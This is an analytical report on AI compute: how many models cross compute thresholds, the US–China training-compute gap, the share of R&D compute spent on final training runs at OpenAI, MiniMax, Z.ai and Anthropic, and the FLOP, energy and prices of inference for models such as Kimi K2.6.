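They also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. A rough calculation gives a similar number. In their method, the largest model typically takes about 16 percent of the year's training compute, so the total is about 6.3 times the largest model's compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 percent of that total, or 5.7 times the largest model. If these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 0.39 of the largest, and 5.7 / 0.39 is about 15. This result doesn't depend on total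 compute, so it stays the same however fast compute grows. If the largest model took 5 percent of the year's compute, the same arithmetic would give 46 models, and at 50 percent it would give 5.

### Developers in China

Epoch AI compared training compute in China with the rest of the world, using data up to January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one organisation behind it was headquartered in China. Within each group, it kept the language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) that were among the ten largest when they came out. It then fitted separate trends to the remaining 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

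Since late 2021, compute for the Chinese models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year, compared with 4.8 for the others. At 2.9 a year, the Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies a gap of about 8 times (2.9² = 8.4).

The size of the gap depends on the fitting method. Epoch considered trend lines with and without a bend or a jump. Under a slightly different rule for choosing among them, compute grew 3.5 times a year in China and 4.3 times elsewhere, and China's lag shrinks to a year and a half, or a factor of about 6.5 in compute. With only the largest model in each group, the rates are 3.1 and 4.2. Chinese compute grew more slowly in every version, but the forecasts differ widely. If the main trends had continued for two years, the gap would have reached about 23 times by January 2027, compared with about 10 times at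 the rates of 3.5 and 4.3.

Newer evidence favours the smaller figure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported in April that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so". It also warned that the models with the most compute do not represent their countries well, because Grok 3, Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro were probably inefficient for their size. Coverage is another weakness, because Chinese models are harder to track through documents in Chinese, although Epoch has made a special effort to find them.

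The gap in total compute is probably larger than the gap in single training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. His estimate covers all of a laboratory's computing, including experiments and serving customers.

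Chinese models are much closer to American models in ability than in compute. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 they have trailed American models on its capabilities index by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. On the 2025 trend, compute outside China grew about 2.5 times in seven months. Given the 8.4-fold compute gap, a Chinese model that matched an American one seven months later would have used about 30 percent of the American model's compute. General progress in methods, at 3 times a year, would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 over those months, leaving a factor of about 1.8 unexplained. This figure is rough because the lag and the compute gap come from different sets of models.

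Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, could easily account for a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that it can cut the compute needed by several times, though it calls the evidence patchy. Only about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's output. The newsletter says distillation is unlikely to close a tenfold gap, partly because small models cannot absorb everything a large one can do and the leading companies could restrict access to their best models.

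### Below the thresholds

Epoch AI's set of notable models becomes a poor guide to the number of models at lower levels of training compute. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Only 156 of them were classed as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A forecast fitted to the 84 could understate the number of models above 10²³ FLOP by a factor of four or more.

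Among models above 10²³ FLOP whose developer Epoch can identify, US developers have trained over half and Chinese developers about a quarter. In September 2025 the European Union had 45 such models and the United Kingdom 41, but Europe's only models among the 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP were two from Mistral.

Most published research uses far less compute than this. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' review of conference papers used four GPUs. Even four H100s running for a full year at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half of the 10²³ level, and they would take 200 years to reach 10²⁵. This may be why the researchers in CSET's questionnaire, except those who already used a lot of compute, worried more about talent and data than about compute. People who study small models, or test large ones that others have trained, may seldom be limited by compute.

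## The final training run and the whole research budget

Counts of models above a threshold and growth rates of the largest runs cover only final training runs, so they leave out most of a developer's R&D compute. At the three companies where analysts have made the comparison, the rest of the R&D compute cost between three and ten times as much as the final training runs.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

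Before a final run, researchers test changes to the model design and the training text on small models. Because the compute a change saves can depend on scale, they test the promising changes again on larger models. Developers often call these preparatory tests "derisking runs".

Each test uses much less compute than the final run, but together the tests can use more. A developer that runs 300 experiments at 1 percent of the final run's compute each, and ten more at 10 percent each, uses four times the final run's compute before that run begins.

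The remainder includes basic research not tied to any model, abandoned runs, and models that the company trains but never releases, such as the three for which Anthropic published only loss figures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also counts synthetic data generation as part of it.

Some R&D compute now goes to inference, to run finished models as research assistants. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

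### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used. Epoch AI reconstructed that bill from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI charged only part of the research cost to 2024. Epoch assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years and had therefore spent about $2 billion on research compute. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch adds them together as $5 billion of R&D compute.

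Epoch then estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's released or announced models cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. The main models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo.

The guess about amortisation changes the result only modestly. If OpenAI's whole research bill was $1 billion, the final runs' share rises to 12 percent, and if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, it falls to 8 percent. The final runs are only 16 percent of even the $3 billion for training alone, so most of what OpenAI classed as training must have gone to something else.

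The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so the totals are not final. Epoch considers them roughly right because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue that year and lost a lot of money, which means it spent much more than $4 billion.

### GPT-4.5 in dollars

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch estimated its cost directly from the hardware:

Cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

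The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute uses the same ranges for chips and days. Epoch thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and it used a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic axis.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
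| Chip-hours | 86 million | 184 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The low and high values are Epoch's 10th and 90th percentiles for each input, so if the three errors are independent, there is about an 80 percent chance that the cost is between $200 million and $750 million. At $750 million, OpenAI's final runs would make up about 17 percent of its R&D compute spending.

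Epoch estimated the cost of the other models from the number of operations used in training. Its range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle of that range would cost about $33 million on H100s at 40 percent utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour. The estimate for Sora Turbo is much less certain, at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the top of that range would cost about $150 million.

GPT-4.5 dominates the total, so the final runs' share depends heavily on which releases Epoch counts toward 2024. Epoch included models released up to the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. Counting only models released during 2024 would have excluded GPT-4.5 and lowered the share to about 2 percent, even though OpenAI probably paid for nearly all of that model's pretraining in 2024.

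### MiniMax and Z.ai

A single company in a single year could be an exception. The next evidence came in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish detailed accounts. Both also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with the R&D compute spending in the accounts. As with OpenAI, they matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

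| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars by working out each model's chip-hours and multiplying them by a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assumed H800 chips and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining, which is lower than Epoch's usual range because the H800 has slower connections. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers then costs about $2.6 million, with a range of $1.2 million to $5.6 million if price and utilisation are both at their extremes.

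DeepSeek-V3's published chip-hours provide a check on Denain and Wu's utilisation range. They take 1,513 trillion FLOP/s as the H800's 8-bit peak. At the middle of their range, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.6 million chip-hours, close to the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported for pretraining. The match is encouraging, but this is one of the best-documented H800 runs and may have influenced the range they chose.

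The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The geometric mean of the first range is about three times that of the second, so the same reinforcement learning would need about three times as much chip time under the appendix's assumption. The difference would matter little for a model whose training is mostly pretraining, but a good deal for recent reasoning models.

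The ranges for the results come from 50,000 simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs. Each simulation used one price and one utilisation for all models, on the assumption that both were market conditions in that period. Errors in price and utilisation therefore do not partly cancel out across models, as they would if each model had its own values.

#### The video model

MiniMax's share depends largely on its video generator, Hailuo 02, but the company disclosed too little to calculate the model's training compute precisely. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million, and took about 40 percent of the company's training compute for 2025. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more.

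Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure underestimates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the experiments that led to them in the R&D total. If Hailuo took a third of all R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the other models' final runs would make up about 18 percent of the remaining compute.

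MiniMax's share for final runs is also uncertain because the cost estimate for Hailuo 02 spans a wide range. With the other models at their central estimates, the share would be about 16 percent if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million and 48 percent, still a minority, if it cost $51 million.

#### Problems with the totals

The R&D totals are uncertain too. Epoch AI lists MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those nine months and the quarter before them, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or use a different definition. If the nine-month figure is right and spending in the earlier quarter matched the average of the other three, MiniMax spent about $189 million over the four quarters, and the final runs' share of R&D compute falls from 22.6 to 17 percent.

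Z.ai's total includes only fees paid to outside providers. The company also owns and leases some hardware, but the prospectus does not report the cost of that hardware separately. Z.ai's true R&D compute is therefore somewhat higher, and the share used for final training runs is somewhat lower.

All these shares are of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP would be higher, because chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments, when they sit idle between runs and while researchers fix failed jobs. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17 percent of its FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of its spending, and MiniMax's for 37 percent, compared with 22.6 percent.

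#### Followers and leaders

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published papers, copy methods that worked elsewhere and train on the output of stronger models. Final runs should then take a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu treat the question as open, and the comparison looks too weak to settle it, because MiniMax's share falls to Z.ai's level when one video model is excluded.

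### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus required before a public share sale in the United States, appeared on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware allows up to $640 million for free users and estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The equivalent figure for the first half of 2025 was $1.20 billion, or 52 percent.

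Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not explain in the filing how it decides how much goes to training, research and serving. If the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude, it also covers more than the R&D compute in the other companies' estimates.

The filing provides a test of the press reports that analysts had relied on. Epoch AI had used articles in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the actual figure for compute and infrastructure as $7.33 billion, so the estimate was 7 percent too low. Epoch reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from similar reports, so this result is some reason to trust that total, but not the split between training and research.

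Anthropic has not published the cost of any final run in 2026, but it has said that most of its models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which allows a rough estimate. A 16-bit run of that size would cost about $175 million on H100s, or 3 percent of the $5.93 billion. About 17 such runs in six months would use half of the money. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5.0, would cost about $525 million, or 9 percent. These percentages could be off by a factor of two or more, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and may pay quite different prices, and reinforcement learning would raise the cost per operation.

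### Compute for safety research

Anthropic has also disclosed how much of its R&D compute goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed compute allocation as one of three things that developers should report. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D and about 12 percent of the compute for R&D that AI systems drove.

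According to Infobae, safety work here includes research on alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so the 6 percent figure is conservative. Anthropic also noted that safety research may need less compute than training a frontier model. A low share of compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low share of staff or attention.

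If 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, and safety work as a whole used only 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, then AI-driven research used at most about half of that R&D compute.

One week is a short sample for measuring safety's share of R&D compute. A large training run occupies many chips for months and then stops, and the safety share would rise when it ended even if safety researchers changed nothing. If a final run was taking 30 percent of R&D compute in July, safety would have had 8.6 percent of the rest. Anthropic has not said what else was running. It plans to publish the measurements regularly and let outside evaluators check them, which would show how much the share varies.

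### When budgets grow faster than runs

A survey of final training runs understates what it cost to create a model, but nobody can say exactly by how much. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, and in 2024 OpenAI spent roughly ten dollars on R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. Multiplying the two would not give the full cost of GPT-4.5, because that year's experiments also served later models and some that OpenAI never released. The $390 million is closer to what a competitor who already knows what works would pay than to the cost of developing such a model from scratch, which is why Denain and Wu think followers could reproduce frontier results for a fraction of the original cost.

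The ratio between final runs and R&D compute also changes over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. The R&D share of its compute spending fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half, which suggests that R&D compute roughly tripled. Yet GPT-5, its main release of 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so final runs alone would be a misleading guide to the trend in OpenAI's R&D compute.

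The same comparison for 2026 is rougher. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, and if half of that goes to R&D, the R&D budget is five times that of 2024. On the assumed durations and prices, GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost $540 million to $1.01 billion, the middle of which is about twice the cost of GPT-4.5's run. The largest run's share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending would then have fallen from about 8 percent in 2024 to about 3 percent in 2026. Astra's figure probably leaves out reinforcement learning, which could raise its share considerably.

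OpenAI's accounts could replace some of these assumptions, but the company has postponed its stock listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If OpenAI's filing resembles Anthropic's, it will show the company's total compute spending, and outsiders will still have to estimate the cost of the final runs.

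## Compute per token and per query

Developers use the rest of their compute mainly to run finished models for users. The compute needed for one answer depends on the model's size, the number of input and output tokens, and the context length. Outsiders can calculate it fairly well for open models.

### FLOP per token

Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in 2026, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP each, these active parameters account for 64 billion FLOP per token.

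Attention, which compares each token with the text before it (the context), adds to this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the formula:

Attention FLOP per token = 2 × (k + v) × context tokens × heads × layers

A head is one of several comparisons between tokens that each layer makes in parallel. For every token, each head uses a list of k numbers to match it with other tokens and passes on a list of v numbers when there is a match. K2.6 has 64 heads in each of 61 layers, and k and v are both 128, so every token of context adds about 2 million FLOP to the compute for each new token.

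The model stores these lists in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. K2.6 compresses them to save memory, but as a result each comparison takes about four times as much compute while the model is writing an answer, or 8 million FLOP per token of context.

| Context length (tokens) | Parameters (billion FLOP per token) | Attention when reading | Attention when writing |
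|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 2 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| 128,000 | 64 | 256 | 1,020 |

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter works well for short conversations. But with 8,000 tokens of context, attention doubles the compute needed to generate a token, and with 128,000 tokens, attention alone takes 16 times as much compute as the operations on the parameters.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

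A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write the answer one token at a time, so the two stages use a chip very differently. Before multiplying, a chip has to move the parameters from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. Each stage takes roughly as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever takes longer.

Epoch AI calculates how long an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 chips takes to read K2.6's parameters from memory. The rack can do 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. The trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

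If 300 people each send an 8,000-token prompt, a system can load the parameters once and use them to process all 2.4 million tokens. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per prompt, or 300 milliseconds in total, while moving the data takes about 1 millisecond, so the total time depends mainly on the speed of the arithmetic.

When the rack generates answers, each load of the parameters produces only 300 tokens, one per person. Loading the parameters and caches takes about 1 millisecond, while the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds. The chips spend more than nine-tenths of the time waiting for memory, so faster chips with the same memory would barely speed up generation.

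Providers can use the idle circuits by serving more people at once, since the chips load the parameters once for everyone, and by reading new prompts while the chips wait for memory. With both methods, output rises until the rack is serving about 870 people, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 people, because attention adds so much of it.

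A third method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses together, loading its parameters only once. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up reading.

Real servers run slower than these calculations predict. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips achieved 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. This lowered the estimate for the GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. The 30 percent figure also reflects communication delays between chips, which the theoretical model leaves out.

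Serving more people at once also makes each person's answer slower. In a benchmark published by the industry group MLCommons in November 2026, a system from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, wrote 48,929 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per request. With five requests, it wrote 804 tokens a second, or 161 per request, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Total output differs by a factor of 61 on the same type of machine, so a figure for tokens per chip means little without the number of users and the speed each one gets.

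Groq and Cerebras avoid the limit on memory speed by putting the memory on the chip itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the speed of Groq's memory as 150 terabytes a second, about 15 times that of Nvidia's B200. But on-chip memory holds far less, so a large model needs many chips.

### Three requests to Kimi K2.6

The table applies the FLOP figures to three typical requests. The request lengths are assumptions, but they are in line with real usage. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Requests from programming agents average about 25,000 input tokens.

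| Request | New tokens read | Tokens written | Average context when writing | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Long reasoning answer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Agent task of 50 steps | 75,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |

The reasoning answer takes about 30 times as much compute as the chat answer, nearly all of it for text the user may never read. The agent task takes almost 700 times as much as the chat answer. The agent starts with a 25,000-token prompt. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens, such as a command, and reads 1,000 tokens of results, so its context grows to 125,000 tokens. Attention accounts for almost nine-tenths of the agent task's compute. The calculation assumes the same compute per token for reading results as for writing, because the model has to compare the results with the compressed cache.

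The total assumes that the server keeps the cache between steps. Without it, the model would have to reread the whole context at every step, processing 3.75 million tokens over the task, and the total would rise nearly ninefold to about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. SemiAnalysis says that agents reuse an extremely high share of their context. It describes serving them as a systems problem, in which providers move caches to cheaper memory and send each conversation back to the machines that hold its cache.

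In a test reported by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius replayed programming sessions on a server with eight B300 chips. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60 percent of its input processing was spent on text it had already processed. With extra storage for caches, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. WEKA had a commercial interest in the result, but the size of the gain is plausible given the calculation for the agent task.

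Caching also makes token counts misleading. Providers usually count every input token, including cached ones. By that count, the agent task uses 3.8 million tokens, although the model processes only 125,000. The task therefore takes 18 billion FLOP per counted token but 550 billion per processed token.

### When inference equals training

Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as running inference on it, so a model's inference compute equals its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that point comes at about 44 trillion tokens.

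In practice, inference matches pretraining after fewer tokens. Attention adds to the compute per token, and if the context is long enough to double it, 22 trillion tokens are enough. The comparison also changes when measured in chip-hours, because chips do fewer operations per second when generating text. DeepSeek's chips ran at 35 percent of their 16-bit peak during pretraining. If they reached 10 percent when serving users, inference would match pretraining in chip-hours after about 13 trillion tokens.

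A single large customer can use that much. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, though most of the tokens were probably cached input. If every request had been like the agent task and gone to K2.6, the month's use would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

A model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning would reach the break-even point later, because the compute it uses to generate text during that stage counts as training.

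### Energy per query

In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), written before chatbots were widely used, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated how much energy image and language models used per input. They combined the FLOP each model needed with the energy efficiency of the chips available at the time. Energy per input grew much more slowly than model size would suggest, because chips had improved and later versions of each technique needed less compute than the first. They warned that total consumption could still rise as AI spread.

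Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell directly measured the energy use of 88 models in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023). Generating text took an average of 0.047 watt-hours per query, and generating an image took 2.9. The text models were far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

Energy figures for commercial chatbots began to appear in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not say what the figure included. In August, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps and explained its method. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, machines kept idle in reserve 0.02, and cooling and power supply 0.02. A narrower count, like those in many earlier estimates, gave 0.10.

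The choice of boundary can thus change the result by more than a factor of two, even for one company's own data. It also matters for a single chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives the H100's power as 700 watts on its own and about 1,370 watts with its share of the server's processor, network connections and cooling.

| What the estimate covers | Power per H100 | Energy for the short chat answer |
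|---|---|---|
| Chip only | 700 W | 0.19 Wh |
| Chip with server, network and cooling | 1,370 W | 0.38 Wh |

These energy figures assume that each H100 runs at 10 percent of its 16-bit peak, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An Epoch AI estimate from February 2025 used nearly the same assumptions for ChatGPT and got 0.3 watt-hours per query. Altman's figure is close to that, which supports the method, though the two figures might not cover the same things.

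Newer hardware uses much less energy per answer. A GB200 rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 output tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.1 watt-hours, even though that answer is much longer than the chat answer in the table. This assumes a full rack, and a half-empty one would use nearly twice as much energy per answer.

Outside measurements of open models have sometimes been much higher than the figures for chatbots. In 2025, MIT Technology Review and researchers at the University of Michigan found that the chips used about 3,350 joules for an average response from Llama 3.1 405B. They doubled this to about 6,700 joules (1.9 watt-hours) to allow for the rest of the data center. Llama 3.1 405B has 13 times as many active parameters as K2.6, so the result is consistent with those lower figures.

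None of these numbers describes long tasks well. A median excludes the effect of rare, very large requests, and an average for 2025 includes few agents. Under the table's H100 assumptions, the agent task would take about 260 watt-hours, counting the whole server. Artificial Analysis has since built a test for this kind of work that replays recorded programming sessions and reports how many agents a system can support per megawatt of measured power while keeping each agent above a fixed speed. Its results are easier to compare than energy per query because every system does the same work.

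### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents are based on a chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is a poor guide to how fast it generates text, because that depends mostly on memory. In November 2026, Epoch's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the reason for the index is that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests.

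The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article from a Russian technology news site, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its connections to other chips, and whether it supports low-precision arithmetic.

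On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and 8 times that of an H200, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. The H200 must therefore have about three times the capacity of the H100, even though the two chips have the same peak FLOP/s and differ mainly in memory.

A rough calculation with K2.6 shows why memory has such a large effect. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes however many people use the system, and a 262,000-token cache takes up another 9.2 gigabytes. The memory left after storing the parameters limits how many requests the system can handle at once.

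| System | Total memory | Left for caches | Requests per chip | Epoch's index (H100 = 1) | Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.14 TB | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 H200s | 1.13 TB | 0.63 TB | 8.5 | about 3 | 1 |
| 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | 20.2 TB | 30 | about 25 | 2.5 |

The parameters fill nearly four-fifths of the memory of eight H100s, but only 2 percent of the memory of the GB300 rack. This difference explains why the number of connected chips matters so much, although the index also reflects speed and can't be reproduced from memory alone. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the nearly identical B300 in a group of eight.

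#### Growth of 4.6 times in a year

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch's estimates of all the chips sold to date. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, capacity for agent requests grew 4.6-fold (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), a doubling time of about 5.5 months. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the same period, a doubling time of about 8.7 months.

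Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, account for most of the difference. According to the Russian article, they made up about 73 percent of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of the peak compute. Google's TPUv7 supplied about 14 percent of the capacity for agents.

The 4.6-fold figure applies to one kind of work. A server that handles short chats with little context needs less memory, so its capacity should have grown at closer to the rate of peak compute. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, which assumed that servers process every prompt from the beginning, found growth of about 3.4 times a year for both short and long prompts.

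The index also measures what the hardware could do and leaves out differences in software. In Epoch AI's test with Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half its calculated output. The growth rate would be the same if every chip fell short by half, but if older chips came closer to their calculated capacity because their software was more mature, true growth would have been slower than 4.6 times.

Epoch AI expects growth in capacity for agents to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year for long if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips will also bring a smaller gain. Epoch AI calculates that the step from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200 will raise capacity about 2.2-fold, compared with 8-fold from the H200 to the GB300.

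### Price per token as a substitute

Analysts often use prices to judge how much compute closed models need. A price reflects cost and profit margin:

Price = cost / (1 − margin)

Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, and OpenAI charges about $30 for GPT-5.5, 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's margin is about 50 percent and that Moonshot sells K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost $15 per million output tokens to serve, 3.75 times as much as K2.6. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, GPT-5.5 has about 120 billion of them. A margin of 75 percent would instead imply 60 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the margin, and that alone could easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

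The guess about Moonshot is doubtful too. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, a GB200 rack costs $180 to $252 an hour. At 400,000 output tokens a second, a million output tokens would cost $0.13 to $0.18, including prompt processing. Moonshot charges more than 20 times as much for the output alone. Either its margin is large, or its servers generate far fewer tokens than Epoch's fully loaded rack because of older chips, idle hours and less efficient software. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, since Epoch's uncalibrated model overestimated real test runs by a factor of 5 on average.

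#### Falling prices

Prices are also a poor guide to changes in compute per query, because the measured rate of price decline depends on what the analyst holds constant.

| Source | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Posted price of the same model | 1.1× |
| Zhu | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of reaching a given benchmark score | 5× to 10× |
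| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model that reaches a given score | 13× |
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Price of reaching a given score, by score level | 9× to 900× |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, gives the two lowest figures. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model, and most of the decline comes from new models that are better for the same money. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. The quality-adjusted rate of decline is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions might have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by a factor of 1.6, though it barely changed the ranking of models.

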